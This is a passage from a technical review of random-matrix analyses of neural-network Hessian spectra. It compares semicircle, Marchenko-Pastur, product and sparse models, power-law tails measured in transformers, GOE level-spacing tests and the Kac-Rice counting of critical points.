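The predictions are close for the top six eigenvectors, and for the top nine at 128 images. A 1/√n rule, which ignores the shared images, would predict 20.4° for the top nine at 128. For the top three, the measured angles grow much more slowly than predicted. Some of this may be measurement error, because there was only one nested series of samples and only ten Lanczos steps were used to find nine eigenvectors. The agreement is not specific to random matrices, because any small errors that average out over examples turn eigenvectors by an angle proportional to the size of the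 error.

The eigenvalues allow a sharper test:

| Images | Largest | Second | Third | Sum of the top nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 897.5 | 431.8 | 220.9 | 2,164 |
| 128 | 639.9 | 357.3 | 319.3 | 1,920 |
| 256 | 462.6 | 324.8 | 248.8 | 1,677 |
| 512 | 522.0 | 296.0 | 262.0 | 1,667 |

The sum of the top nine eigenvalues falls as the sample grows, as it must on average by the argument at the start of this section, but the semicircle rule cannot explain the individual values. Under that rule, raising the top eigenvalue from 522 to 897.5 would take a noise scale of s = 443. The edge of the bulk would then be at 885, and the other eight outliers, all below the threshold of 443, would be lost in the bulk. The measured spectrum still shows them, and the network's median bulk eigenvalue is only 0.013. The rule also cannot explain why the top eigenvalue was lower at 256 images than at 512. In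 another run on 128 images, Vigna and Bontemps obtained 829 instead of 640, so chance variation between samples is large, as it was for VGG-16.

The angles support the same conclusion. At 256 images, the largest principal angle for the top six eigenvectors was 23.7°. If this is the tilt of the sixth outlier, whose eigenvalue is 95.7, then s is about 38. With that s, the third outlier, whose eigenvalue is 262, should tilt by only 8°, but the largest angle for the top three was 35.5°. In the semicircle model, the outliers tilt towards the bulk and hardly mix with each other, because the noise connecting any two of them is about s/√P, or less than 0.01. The measurements fit better if the outliers mix strongly with each other, because turning the third eigenvector towards the fourth changes the space spanned by the top three but does not change the space spanned by the top six.

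A direct comparison of the eigenvectors also shows this mixing. At 64 images, the mean cosine between each eigenvector and the reference eigenvector of the same rank was 0.29. Matching each eigenvector with its closest counterpart instead raised the mean to 0.52, so some had changed rank. One likely source of the mixing is chance variation in the number of images per class. A random sample of 64 images from ten equally common classes has 6.4 per class on average, with a standard deviation of 2.4. If the outliers come from differences between classes, as Papyan argued, this variation will raise some outlier eigenvalues, lower others and mix their eigenvectors.

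## Does the measured bulk have the shape the models predict?

The semicircle and Marchenko-Pastur laws predict the bulk's shape precisely, and their predictions could be right even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. Granziol took this argument from nuclear physics. Eugene Wigner replaced the equations of a heavy nucleus with a random symmetric matrix and matched the measured gaps between the nucleus's energy levels, although the forces inside a nucleus are not random. Granziol's 2020 comparison found that network spectra do not agree with the random-matrix laws. If they had agreed, the models' unrealistic independence assumptions might have been harmless.

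### Three matrices, two laws

The networks were VGG-16, with and without batch normalisation, and PreResNet-110, each trained for 300 epochs on CIFAR-100. Granziol estimated the spectra of three matrices with Lanczos iteration, re-orthogonalising at every step, and compared them with the laws theorists had assumed.

| Matrix | Networks | Assumed law | Measured spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian | VGG-16 with batch normalisation, PreResNet-110 | Semicircle | Large peak at zero, asymmetric bulk, outliers |
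| Gauss-Newton matrix | VGG-16 | Marchenko-Pastur | Peak at zero, no gap beside it, fast decay away from zero |
| Residual matrix | VGG-16 | Semicircle | Sharp peak near zero, decaying tails, some outliers |

A semicircle is symmetric, and on a logarithmic scale it looks nearly flat until it stops abruptly at its edges. The measured Hessian and residual spectra instead have most of their mass in a narrow peak and thin out gradually on either side. The residual matrix also had outliers, though smaller than those of the Gauss-Newton matrix, whereas Papyan had found none that came from the residual.

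When q exceeds 1, the Marchenko-Pastur law predicts a gap between the zero eigenvalues of the Gauss-Newton matrix and all the others. In Granziol's illustration, with q = 6, 83% of the eigenvalues are zero and the rest lie between 2.1σ² and 11.9σ². The measured spectrum has no such gap, and most of its nonzero eigenvalues lie very close to zero. Lanczos iteration is unlikely to have hidden a gap, because in exact arithmetic it places at most one Ritz value inside any gap.

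Changing the scale of the law doesn't help. A small σ moves the lower edge close to zero, but it moves the upper edge down by the same factor. The ratio of the two edges depends only on q:

((√q + 1)/(√q − 1))².

For VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, the Gauss-Newton matrix has rank at most 4.95 million out of 15.3 million. If that many independent vectors contributed, q would be 3.1 and the largest eigenvalue in the bulk would be only 13 times the smallest non-zero one.

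Training a network until it makes no errors on the training set does not remove the residual matrix. Granziol trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, without data augmentation, to 100% training accuracy and a loss of about 0.001. The Hessian still had an eigenvalue of −0.004 or lower, and the Gauss-Newton matrix cannot have negative eigenvalues. The residual remains because the cross-entropy loss is above zero even when the network classifies every image correctly.

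### Are the networks too small for the laws?

The laws hold exactly only for infinitely large matrices, but Granziol argues that the spectrum of a matrix with ten million rows should be very close to them. Up to unknown constants, the error for a network with P parameters generally shrinks as P^(−1/4), which gives 1.6% for VGG-16. For a Marchenko-Pastur law with q near 1, it shrinks more slowly, as P^(−5/48), which gives 18%.

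This argument is weaker than it looks, because the rates apply to the share of eigenvalues below any given value. In Granziol's other measurements, about 99.9% of the Hessian eigenvalues of VGG-16 are near zero. A very narrow semicircle could account for all of those eigenvalues, leaving only about 0.1% misplaced, well within an error of 1.6%.

But that 0.1% is about 15,000 eigenvalues. Sharper theorems show that the largest eigenvalue of a Wigner matrix with light-tailed entries typically differs from the edge by about P^(−2/3) of the radius, which is less than two parts in 100,000 here. Finite size therefore cannot explain thousands of eigenvalues far outside the edge, so the Hessian must have structure that a Wigner matrix lacks.

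### Products of random matrices

Granziol looked for random matrices that do have a peak at zero. One candidate is a product of l independent Gaussian matrices. This is a natural choice for a network because the derivatives of its outputs contain products of layer matrices. Each factor stretches some directions and shrinks others, and after many factors most directions have shrunk greatly.

The eigenvalues of such a product are complex numbers. For large square matrices they fill a disc of radius σ, with a density per unit area of

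|λ|^(−2+2/l) / (πlσ^(2/l)).

The share of eigenvalues within a distance r of zero is therefore (r/σ)^(2/l). The share within a tenth of the radius is 1% for a single matrix, 40% for a product of five, and 95% for a product of 100.

Granziol fitted the power |λ|^(−2+2/l) to the spectrum of VGG-16's residual matrix, reported excellent agreement, and presented a simulated product of 100 matrices that looked similar. For l = 100, the exponent is −1.98. But the formula describes density on a plane, while the residual matrix is symmetric, so its eigenvalues lie on a line. A ring of radius r has a circumference of 2πr, so the number of product eigenvalues at distance r from zero follows r^(−1+2/l), with an exponent of −0.98. The fit is evidence that the residual spectrum falls roughly as the inverse square of the eigenvalue, which is faster than the number of product eigenvalues falls with distance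 from zero.

To model the Gauss-Newton matrix, Granziol multiplied a product of five matrices by its own transpose, which makes the eigenvalues real and non-negative. The simulated spectra looked much like the measured spectrum. For s square factors, Granziol gives the density near zero as λ^(−(1+1/s)), but this would put infinitely many eigenvalues near zero. The correct power is λ^(−s/(s+1)). At s = 1 this gives λ^(−1/2), which matches the Marchenko-Pastur law for a single square matrix (q = 1).

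Multiplying matrices can also produce eigenvalues that are exactly zero. If a 5,000 × 5,000 product includes a matrix of width 1,000, its rank is at most 1,000, so at least 80% of its eigenvalues are zero. Granziol infers that uneven layer widths make the Hessian more degenerate, and derives an approximation in which greater depth does too. The second inference can only apply to eigenvalues near zero, because the rank of a product of Gaussian matrices equals its smallest dimension, and adding factors that are no narrower doesn't change that.

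Granziol also sees support for these models in the low-loss curves that connect separately trained networks, because such curves require flat directions. But a curve needs only one flat direction at each point, and even a semicircle with 15.3 million eigenvalues has about 19,000 whose magnitude is less than a thousandth of its radius.

### Sparse random matrices

The other candidate is a Wigner matrix in which most entries are zero. Each entry is non-zero with probability k/P, so a row has k non-zero entries on average, however large the matrix is.

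Empty rows are the simplest source of the peak at zero. At k = 1, the value in Granziol's basic simulations, a fraction 1/e (about 37%) of the rows are empty, and each contributes a zero eigenvalue. Rows whose only non-zero entry is in the same column add more zeros because they are linearly dependent. Rows with unusually many non-zero entries produce eigenvalues beyond the edge of the semicircle.

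Granziol judged by eye that sparse matrices resemble the measured spectra much better than dense ones, and that products of two sparse matrices look better still. But their tails are too thin. When all the non-zero entries have size 1, the density far from zero falls roughly as (ek/λ²)^(λ²). At k = 1, this drops from about 2 × 10⁻⁵ at λ = 3 to 4 × 10⁻⁴¹ at λ = 6, whereas an inverse-square law would drop by a factor of four.

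To see whether real Hessians are sparse, Granziol sampled rows from the Hessian of VGG-16. About 8% of the entries were smaller than 10⁻⁸, which Granziol takes as the precision limit of the hardware, and 84% were smaller than 10⁻⁶. The model with k = 1 needs about one non-zero entry per row, but these figures leave about 14 million per row above the precision limit. Granziol concluded that sparsity affects the spectrum but cannot determine it alone.

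Small entries are also weak evidence of sparsity, because in a large matrix they add up. If every entry had magnitude 10⁻⁶ and a random sign, the spectrum would be a semicircle reaching 2 × 10⁻⁶ × √P, or about 0.008. That is twice the size of the negative eigenvalue that Granziol found on CIFAR-10.

The same problem affects later measurements on language models. In *HessFormer*, Granziol computed single columns of the Hessian and found that 99.8% of the entries were below 10⁻⁸ for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and 94% for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia. Granziol took this as evidence that the Hessian is sparse to within machine precision. But machine precision limits the relative error of a number, and single-precision arithmetic can represent values far below 10⁻⁸. Even a dense random matrix must have smaller entries as P grows, or its spectrum would widen without limit.

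### Does a good fit identify the mechanism?

Matrix products and sparse matrices have little in common, but both gave a convincing peak at zero, and many other constructions do too. For example, suppose a noise matrix consists of independent blocks, one for each group of weights, and each block has a semicircle spectrum with its own noise scale s. The total spectrum is then a mixture of semicircles with the same centre. If the scales have a density proportional to s^(−β) over a wide range, the mixture follows |λ|^(−β) over the same range. Ordinary semicircle noise can therefore produce any power law if its strength varies enough between groups of weights.

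Telling these mechanisms apart requires predictions about something other than the fitted curve. For example, if the number of factors in the product model represented the network's depth, the exponent should be −1.875 for 16 layers and −1.98 for 110. But Granziol fitted only the residual matrix of VGG-16, and these two slopes would be hard to distinguish on a plot anyway.

Granziol and Juarev have in effect tested the block model. They multiplied the Hessian by a random vector, then set the vector to zero outside one layer and multiplied again. If the Hessian consisted of separate blocks for each layer, the two products would agree within that layer. For a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters and 28 layers, the relative difference was 0.94 and the cosine between the two results was 0.31. This implies that only about a tenth of the squared length of the product comes from curvature within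 the layer, so independent layer blocks describe this Hessian poorly.

On a DeepSeek coding model with 1.3 billion parameters, the relative difference was 1.21 and the cosine was almost zero. Granziol and Juarev interpret this as strong coupling between layers, but numerical noise in the finite differences is a likelier explanation. With exact arithmetic, the squares of the relative difference and the cosine should add up to about 1, because the contributions from inside and outside the layer are uncorrelated on average for a random vector. They add up to 0.98 for Qwen and 1.47 for the coding model.

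### Power laws in trained networks

A power law describes the shape of a bulk without naming a mechanism. *On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning* (2022) used Lanczos iteration to compare trained and randomly initialised networks, and reported that the eigenvalues of trained networks approximately follow one. The law has two equivalent forms. If the density falls as λ^(−β), the number of eigenvalues above λ falls as λ^(−(β−1)). Setting that number equal to the rank i, counted from the largest eigenvalue down, gives

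λᵢ ∝ i^(−α), with α = 1/(β − 1).

An inverse-square density therefore corresponds to α = 1, where the hundredth eigenvalue is a tenth of the tenth.

Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Overlooked Hessian Structure*, reported the same pattern in convolutional networks and language models. They propose a maximum-entropy explanation, which picks the least specific distribution compatible with some constraint. This explanation is only as strong as the reason for choosing the constraint, because that choice determines the distribution. For positive numbers above a minimum, fixing the average logarithm gives a power law, whereas fixing the average gives an exponential.

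A straight line on a logarithmic plot is convincing only if it spans a long range, because many curves look straight over a factor of about ten. The models in this work also had fewer than a billion parameters, according to Granziol and Juarev. The main difficulty is reaching far enough down the spectrum, which takes many more Lanczos steps than most studies have used.

### A spectrum over six orders of magnitude

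In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) ran 1,200 steps on a transformer with 168 million weights, 150 million of them outside the embedding and unembedding layers. They trained it on three billion tokens of web text with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. The training batches contained 1, 64 or 1,024 sequences of 1,024 tokens.

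They measured both the Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix, each with and without Adam's rescaling. The rescaled Hessian is D⁻¹H, where D is a diagonal matrix of typical gradient sizes. Its eigenvalues are real even though it isn't symmetric, because it shares them with the symmetric matrix D^(−1/2)HD^(−1/2).

According to Meterez and colleagues, m Lanczos steps resolve eigenvalues down to about 1/m² of the largest, so 1,200 steps cover a factor of more than a million. Because of the rounding errors described in the first section, the simplest form of the iteration lost accuracy after about 100 steps. They therefore stored all 1,200 vectors, which took about 750 gigabytes spread over 16 GPUs, and re-orthogonalised twice at every step. They also computed error bands for the rank of each eigenvalue and tested the method on artificial spectra with known power laws, which it recovered closely.

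For models trained with batch sizes of 1 and 64, the spectrum splits into a head and a tail near rank 8,192, the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The eigenvectors of the head lie mostly in the unembedding layer, which turns the network's internal state into a score for every token. Since each token is a class, the head resembles the outliers found in image classifiers, where there is one per class. All the models had the same vocabulary size, so these runs don't test whether the split moves when the vocabulary size changes.

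At a batch size of 1,024, the split disappears. Meterez and colleagues suggest that Adam's rescaling can fully cancel the unembedding layer's curvature when gradients are accurate, but only takes its square root when they are noisy.

The tail's eigenvectors are spread over all layer types, roughly in proportion to the number of weights in each. A power-law fit to the tail gives α ≈ 0.96 for the Gauss-Newton matrix and α ≈ 0.65 for the Hessian, which correspond to densities falling as λ^(−2.04) and λ^(−2.54). The spectra changed little between the middle and the end of training.

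Meterez and colleagues call the tail universal. After they rescaled the curves to agree at rank one million, the Gauss-Newton tails matched from rank 100,000 to ten million for all three training batch sizes, with or without Adam's rescaling. The Hessian tails matched less closely. This agreement across models is a much stronger result than a fit to a single curve, because the same shape appears despite different training noise and different heads. The comparison does not show how much the tail depends on the measurement sample, since the standard measurement used ten million tokens for every training batch size.

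The match covers a narrower range of eigenvalues than the whole spectrum, which spans six orders of magnitude. Over a hundredfold range of ranks, a power law with α = 0.96 falls by a factor of 83, and one with α = 0.65 by a factor of 20. Rank ten million is only 6% of the way through the 168 million eigenvalues, and most of the bulk is still too close to zero to resolve.

The different exponents show that the residual matrix matters in the tail. If both fits held from rank 100,000 to ten million, the ratio of Hessian to Gauss-Newton eigenvalues at the same rank would grow about fourfold. This is consistent with Papyan's finding that the residual supplies most of the energy in the bulk in image classifiers.

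Negative eigenvalues of the rescaled Hessian were about as large in magnitude as the positive ones at a batch size of 64, and considerably larger at 1,024. Their eigenvectors lie almost entirely in the input weight matrices of the transformer's feed-forward layers. Meterez and colleagues suspect that the cause is units that are almost never active. Such units have tiny gradients, and dividing by these makes the rescaled curvature huge.

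Meterez and colleagues also measured how the gradient g divides among the eigenvectors of the rescaled matrices. In a quadratic approximation, eigenvector uᵢ, with eigenvalue λᵢ, accounts for (uᵢᵀg)²/(2λᵢ) of the loss that training could still remove. In the resolved tail, this amount falls slowly with rank i, as i^(−0.1) to i^(−0.2) for the Gauss-Newton matrix and i^(−0.3) to i^(−0.6) for the Hessian. With an exponent of −0.15, ranks one million to ten million account for about seven times as much removable loss as ranks 100,000 to one million.

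This appears to contradict the view that only the outliers carry information about the task, but noise in the gradient could produce much the same result. For a well-calibrated model, the sampling variance of the gradient along uᵢ is proportional to λᵢ, so pure noise would give an exponent of zero, which is not far from the measured values.

### What ten steps can show in a larger model

The published spectra of models with 12 to 120 billion parameters come from 10 or 20 Lanczos steps, except for one run with four. Ten steps resolve eigenvalues down to about a hundredth of the largest, according to the 1/m² rule. Meterez and colleagues estimate that having both large positive and large negative eigenvalues in the Hessian halves the effective number of steps, which would make the resolution coarser.

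In the 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the single point representing the bulk was more than five million times smaller than the largest outlier. By the same rule, resolving eigenvalues that small would take about 2,400 steps, or about 300 days of computing at three hours per product. The stored vectors would fill 670 terabytes. Faster products would reduce the time but not the storage. Lower precision might halve the storage. Granziol and Juarev saw little change with 16-bit vectors on Pythia-160M, but Meterez and colleagues found that their deep probes lost accuracy with 16-bit storage.

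Shallow probes can still show how the most extreme eigenvalues respond to the data. Granziol found that Pythia-12B's negative eigenvalues disappeared on a larger sample of the Pile, the text it was trained on, but that large negative eigenvalues remained on Wikipedia text. Granziol and Juarev read the negative eigenvalues of OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter model as a sign that it had not memorised the test text. They call their plot only indicative because they don't know the model's training data. They also used sequences of just 64 tokens, which give the model little context. Meterez and colleagues' explanation for the negative eigenvalues they found does not directly apply here, because it depends on Adam's rescaling and these measurements used the raw Hessian.

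Comparing spectra from two datasets is more informative than examining a single spectrum computed in few steps, because the method's limits affect both. Granziol ran 30 steps on a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters. With random data, the spectrum had a large peak near zero, a bounded range and no outliers, and in one setting it resembled a semicircle with a spike in the middle. With news text, it had outliers and a slower decay that looked like a power law. The weights were identical, so structure in the data must have caused the difference. But 30 steps are too few to measure an exponent.

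### Which models a power-law tail rules out

The transformer's tail is a direct test of the standard laws. The table shows how far these laws predict the eigenvalues will fall between rank 100,000 and rank ten million in a matrix with 168 million rows.

| Spectrum | Factor by which eigenvalues fall |
|---|---|
| Semicircle | 1.3 |
| Marchenko-Pastur, with at least ten million non-zero eigenvalues | at most 2.7 |
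| Fitted Hessian tail, α = 0.65 | 20 |
| Fitted Gauss-Newton tail, α = 0.96 | 83 |

Changing the scale cannot fix the mismatch in the first two rows, because the scale cancels in the ratio. This rules out both a single semicircle and a Marchenko-Pastur law with equal variance in every direction as models of the resolved tail. A sparse Wigner matrix also fails, because its tail falls faster than any power law.

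Products of Gaussian matrices can match the total fall in the eigenvalues if they have enough factors, but they don't match its shape. When a product of 30 square Gaussian matrices is multiplied by its own transpose, the eigenvalues of the result fall by less than a factor of two from rank 100,000 to one million, and by more than a factor of 15 from one million to ten million. A power law with α = 0.96 falls by a factor of nine in both intervals.

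This test does not rule out noise whose strength varies widely between directions, as the mixture of semicircles showed. It also does not rule out a sample covariance matrix whose true eigenvalues already follow a power law, or a bulk that contains no noise at all. The general additive model in *Universal characteristics of deep neural network loss surfaces from random matrix theory* remains possible too, because it allows almost any noise spectrum with finite edges. For the same reason, the shape of the bulk can hardly count as evidence for that model.

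A very narrow semicircle could also be hidden among the 94% of Hessian eigenvalues beyond rank ten million. If halving the number of steps correctly describes the resolution for the Hessian, its edge is at most about three millionths of the largest eigenvalue.

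## Do the gaps between neighbouring eigenvalues follow random-matrix statistics?

The density of a spectrum gives the number of eigenvalues in each region but not their spacing. A thousand eigenvalues between 0 and 1 could be evenly spaced, scattered independently or bunched in pairs, and a histogram with 20 bars would look much the same in all three cases. Random-matrix theory makes a separate prediction about the spacing, which can hold even though the semicircle and Marchenko-Pastur laws do not fit the measured bulk.

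### Two ways to measure gaps

Raw gaps are smaller where eigenvalues are denser, so physicists first remove the effect of the density. They call this unfolding. It replaces each eigenvalue λᵢ by I(λᵢ), the expected number of eigenvalues below it. The unfolded gap

sᵢ = I(λᵢ) − I(λᵢ₋₁)

then averages 1 in every part of the spectrum. Where there are 1,000 eigenvalues per unit of curvature, for example, a raw gap of 0.002 becomes 2.

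The prediction for a GOE matrix comes from the 2 × 2 case. If the diagonal entries are a and c and the off-diagonal entry is b, the gap between the two eigenvalues is √((a − c)² + 4b²). In the GOE, a − c and 2b are independent Gaussian numbers with the same variance, so the gap is the length of a random Gaussian vector in the plane. Scaled to have mean 1, it has the density

p(s) = (πs/2) exp(−πs²/4).

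This formula, the Wigner surmise, is exact only for 2 × 2 matrices but very accurate for larger ones. Small gaps are rare because a gap of zero requires both a = c and b = 0. Physicists call this level repulsion.

Independent eigenvalues do not repel each other, and their gaps follow the exponential law p(s) = e^(−s). About 9.5% of these gaps are shorter than a tenth of the mean gap, compared with 0.8% under the surmise. 5% are longer than three times the mean, compared with 0.09% under the surmise.

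Unfolding requires a good estimate of I, and Tekur, Bhosale and Santhanam (2018), in *Higher-order spacing ratios in random matrix theory and complex quantum systems*, call it cumbersome and sometimes ambiguous. The ratio r of one gap to the previous one avoids the problem, because the local density cancels. *The distribution of the ratio of consecutive level spacings* (2012) derives a formula for r from 3 × 3 GOE matrices:

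p(r) = 27(r + r²) / (8(1 + r + r²)^(5/2)).

*Probability Distribution of the Ratio of Consecutive Level Spacings* (2013) gives the density of the ratio r between consecutive spacings as 1/(1 + r)² for independent eigenvalues. This ratio exceeds 10 in 9.1% of cases, compared with about 1.5% for the GOE.

### Why very different matrices have the same gaps

Large symmetric random matrices have GOE gaps away from the edges of the spectrum, under very mild conditions on their density, according to *Average weighted ratio of consecutive level spacings for infinite-dimensional orthogonal random matrices* (2025). Mathematicians call this universality. For example, a matrix with a semicircle density and one with a Marchenko-Pastur density have the same gap statistics.

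*Universal characteristics of deep neural network loss surfaces from random matrix theory* outlines the usual proof that eigenvalue gaps follow GOE statistics. The proof adds independent Gaussian noise to the entries of a matrix, a little at a time. The noise makes every pair of eigenvalues repel with a strength inversely proportional to the distance between them. Close neighbours repel so strongly that their gaps settle into the GOE pattern long before the overall density changes. The proof needs a local law, a theorem that the eigenvalues follow a fixed density closely even in intervals only slightly wider than a typical gap. The last step shows that removing the noise does not change the gap statistics.

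Noise too weak to visibly change the eigenvalue density can still give a fixed matrix GOE gap statistics. If P eigenvalues are spread over a width W, neighbours are about W/P apart. Semicircle noise with scale s couples two neighbouring eigenvectors with a strength of about s/√P, which exceeds their gap once s is larger than W/√P. This threshold is 0.7% of the width for 20,000 weights and 0.01% for 100 million.

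### The experiments

Baskerville, Granziol and Keating were the first to measure these gaps in neural-network Hessians, in *Appearance of random matrix theory in deep learning* (2021; journal version 2022). Lanczos iteration does not resolve individual eigenvalues in the bulk, so they used networks small enough that they could compute the full Hessian, by applying automatic differentiation twice, and then all of its eigenvalues.

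| Task | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Logistic regression | 7,850 |
| MNIST digits | Two hidden layers | nearly 10,000 |
| MNIST digits | Three hidden layers | 20,060 |
| CIFAR-10 images | Logistic regression on features from a pretrained ResNet-34 | about 5,100 |
| CIFAR-10 images | Small convolutional network | about 19,000 |
| Bike rentals, predicted from 13 features | Three hidden layers, squared loss | about 16,600 |

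They computed unfolded gaps only for batches of 64 examples, because estimating I requires many spectra from the same network. They used a random two thirds of the batch Hessians to estimate I and unfolded the rest. They could also compute gap ratios over whole datasets, because these require only one spectrum.

None of the densities was a semicircle, but the histograms of gaps and ratios closely followed the GOE curves. Baskerville and colleagues saw no difference between trained and untrained networks, between training and test data, or between batches and whole datasets. The Gauss-Newton matrix of the bike-rental network gave the same result.

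They judged the match by eye and reported no measure of fit. In an earlier version of the paper, *Applicability of Random Matrix Theory in Deep Learning* (2021), they said the agreement was arguably stronger for the ratios than for the unfolded gaps, and attributed the difference to errors in unfolding. They had to remove all eigenvalues smaller than 10⁻²⁰ in magnitude before the unfolded gaps matched the surmise. For the network with three hidden layers, these eigenvalues made up 29% to 40% of the spectrum.

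### Rounding errors among the eigenvalues

A cut-off of 10⁻²⁰ is too low to remove every eigenvalue that is nonzero only because of rounding error. Double-precision arithmetic leaves errors of about 10⁻¹⁶ times the largest eigenvalue, and single precision leaves much larger ones, so an eigenvalue that should be exactly zero can come out well above the cut-off.

For logistic regression, the Hessian equals the Gauss-Newton matrix, so a batch of 64 images in ten classes gives at most 64 × 9 = 576 non-zero eigenvalues. With the ResNet features, the Hessian has about 5,100 eigenvalues, so about 89% of the gaps must have been between numbers that should have been zero. Baskerville and colleagues found GOE gaps in this case without any cut-off. Rounding errors act like a small, dense, irregular matrix added to the true one, and such a matrix could easily have GOE gaps of its own.

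The network with three hidden layers has a similar problem. In a ReLU network, the residual matrix has a zero entry for any two weights in the same layer. Half of this network's weights are in its third layer, and for a batch of 64 images the other layers contribute at most 2,750 directions. The residual matrix therefore has a rank of at most twice that, or 5,500. Adding 576 for the Gauss-Newton matrix gives at most 6,076 non-zero eigenvalues, or 30% of the total. The cut-off kept 60% to 71% of the eigenvalues, so about half or more of those kept were rounding errors. The bike-rental network has one output, so its Gauss-Newton matrix for a batch has at most 64 non-zero eigenvalues out of 16,600.

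The ratios computed over whole datasets are more reliable, because thousands of images impose no such limit. Keating's talk *Machine Learning and Random Matrices* (2024) also compared cut-offs for an untrained logistic regression on MNIST. The largest unfolded gaps were about 40 times the mean with no cut-off, about 17 times with a cut-off of 10⁻¹⁰, and about 6 times with a cut-off of 10⁻⁴, which should exclude most rounding errors. A GOE matrix would practically never have a gap above 6 times the mean. The repulsion is therefore probably not just an effect of rounding, but the published histograms for batches of 64 are weak evidence for it.

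### Do GOE gaps mean that the bulk is noise?

If the eigenvalues of actual Hessians repel each other, that rules out explaining the bulk's shape as a mixture of semicircles from independent blocks of weights. The density alone cannot rule this out, because such a mixture can reproduce a power law. But eigenvalues from different blocks do not repel each other. With m independent blocks that are equally dense in some part of the spectrum, the density of gaps at s = 0 is 1 − 1/m instead of zero, so even two blocks would produce many more small gaps than the surmise predicts.

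However, GOE gaps can arise without sampling noise, so finding them does not show that the bulk is sampling noise. They arise this way in the linear teacher-student network of Couto and colleagues, where the spread of the non-zero eigenvalues comes entirely from random weights. The measured gaps also looked the same for 64 examples as for a whole dataset, so they cannot be used to measure how much noise a Hessian contains.

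GOE gaps do not imply a semicircle density either. Sample covariance matrices, for example, have GOE gaps but a different density. Baskerville and colleagues gave a weaker example, a random loss function whose Hessians had GOE gap ratios but whose pooled histograms sometimes differed from a semicircle. By their covariance formula, each Hessian is a GOE matrix plus one random number added to every diagonal entry. That number shifts all the eigenvalues by the same amount, so the gaps are unchanged and each matrix still has a semicircle density. The pooled histogram has a different shape because it combines 100 matrices with different shifts.

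A Hessian without sampling noise can have gaps very unlike those of the GOE. For example, Arjevani studied a three-layer ReLU network trained on two Gaussian clusters, using the expected loss. Without the final layer's bias terms, symmetry makes every non-zero eigenvalue occur twice, so half of the gaps between them are exactly zero. Restoring the bias terms splits two of these pairs. Real data do not have this exact symmetry.

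Baskerville and colleagues also suggested a link to chaos. Quantum systems whose classical counterparts are chaotic have GOE-like gaps, whereas simpler, solvable systems have exponentially distributed ones. They inferred from this parallel that a network's training cannot be reduced to a smaller set of equations. The analogy is loose because, in a quadratic approximation of the loss, gradient descent moves independently along each eigenvector, whatever the gaps between the eigenvalues.

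### Tests on larger networks

No one appears to have published a gap test on the Hessian of a larger or newer network. Keating's 2024 talk still relied on the original experiments. A somewhat larger test would be feasible. A Hessian with 100,000 rows takes up 80 gigabytes in double precision, and diagonalising it takes about 124 times as much arithmetic as diagonalising the largest matrix in the original study. Language models are far too large for this method.

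*Universal characteristics of deep neural network loss surfaces from random matrix theory* treats its fits to outliers as indirect evidence for universal statistics in larger networks, but those fits were of mixed quality.

Researchers have tested the gaps in larger networks only for weight matrices. *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (2022) tests fully connected and convolutional layers, including those of large ImageNet classifiers. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest difference between two cumulative distributions, did not reject the Wigner surmise at the 5% level for any network type. The paper also fits a family of curves whose parameter β is 0 for the exponential law and 1 for the surmise, and finds values close to 1.

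The paper concludes that most of the weights remain random after training. As with Hessians, universality makes this inference doubtful, because a weight matrix could contain a lot of learned structure and still have GOE gaps.

### Counting critical points without a semicircle

The spin-glass results on minima and saddles depended on a GOE Hessian. *Universal characteristics of deep neural network loss surfaces from random matrix theory* attempts a similar count for a Hessian with almost any density. It starts from the Kac-Rice formula, which gives the expected number of critical points in a region of weight space:

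expected number = ∫ φ(w) E|det H(w)| dw.

Here φ(w) is the probability density of a zero gradient at w, with the randomness coming from the choice of batch. The determinant is the product of all P eigenvalues. In a large random matrix, its average size often depends only on the spectral density:

(1/P) log E|det H| ≈ average of log|λ| over the spectrum.

This property, called self-averaging, allows any density to replace the semicircle. The paper argues that the peak at zero in measured spectra makes the average of log|λ| negative, so the determinant is exponentially small and critical points are scarce. Critical points should be absent where the true gradient is large, but there may be exponentially many near points where it is zero, unless the weights are large. Larger batches should simplify the loss surface.

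The argument depends on several assumptions that the paper does not prove for neural networks:

- The Kac-Rice formula applies to the loss.
- The determinant self-averages, and free addition gives the density of the batch Hessian.
- The most likely value of the gradient noise is zero.
- The variance of the gradient grows with the length of the weight vector.

GOE gaps offer only limited support for these assumptions. The theorems show that a local law leads to GOE gaps, but not the converse. Self-averaging also concerns the whole spectrum, including the eigenvalues closest to zero, not just the gaps.

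Small curvatures also don't necessarily imply few critical points. Multiplying the loss by 1,000 adds 6.9 to every log|λ| without creating any critical points, because φ falls by a factor of 1,000 for each weight. The sign of the average log|λ| is therefore uninformative until it is compared with the gradient noise. Directions with no Gauss-Newton curvature averaged over the training set also have no gradient in any batch from it, so the flat directions that make the determinant small also make φ large. If these directions are exactly flat, the critical points form continuous valleys, and the formula no longer counts them.

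The paper's second result is a random-matrix theorem about saddles whose share of downhill directions shrinks to zero as P grows. It shows that, on an exponential scale, these saddles are no more numerous than minima. The matrix does not have to be GOE, but the probability of large departures from the limiting density must fall faster than exp(−CP log P) for every constant C. This result is weaker than the layering claim for spin glasses, because it allows saddles and minima to be equally common at the same loss.

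## Is the bulk sampling noise, or would it remain with unlimited data?

To test whether the bulk is sampling noise, one can keep the weights fixed and measure the Hessian on more and more examples. Sampling noise shrinks at a known rate, while curvature that belongs to the expected loss stays. This test is more direct than examining the shape of the bulk or the gaps between its eigenvalues, because the answer can't be determined from either.

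### How the spectrum should change with more examples

Let H be the true Hessian and Hₙ the average of n per-example Hessians, computed on examples that played no part in choosing the weights. Write Hₙ = H + X. As in the first section, the mean squared eigenvalue is the sum of the squared entries divided by P. Each entry of X has mean zero, so the cross terms between H and X average to zero, and the variance of each entry falls as 1/n. This gives

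mean squared eigenvalue of Hₙ = m + v/n,

on average over samples. Here m is the mean squared eigenvalue of the true Hessian, and v is the expected mean squared eigenvalue of the fluctuation from a single example. The formula needs no random-matrix theory, and it holds for any spectrum and any correlation between the entries. For batches from the training set, the variance factor that Granziol and colleagues derived gives the same result with the empirical Hessian in place of H and 1/n − 1/N in place of 1/n.

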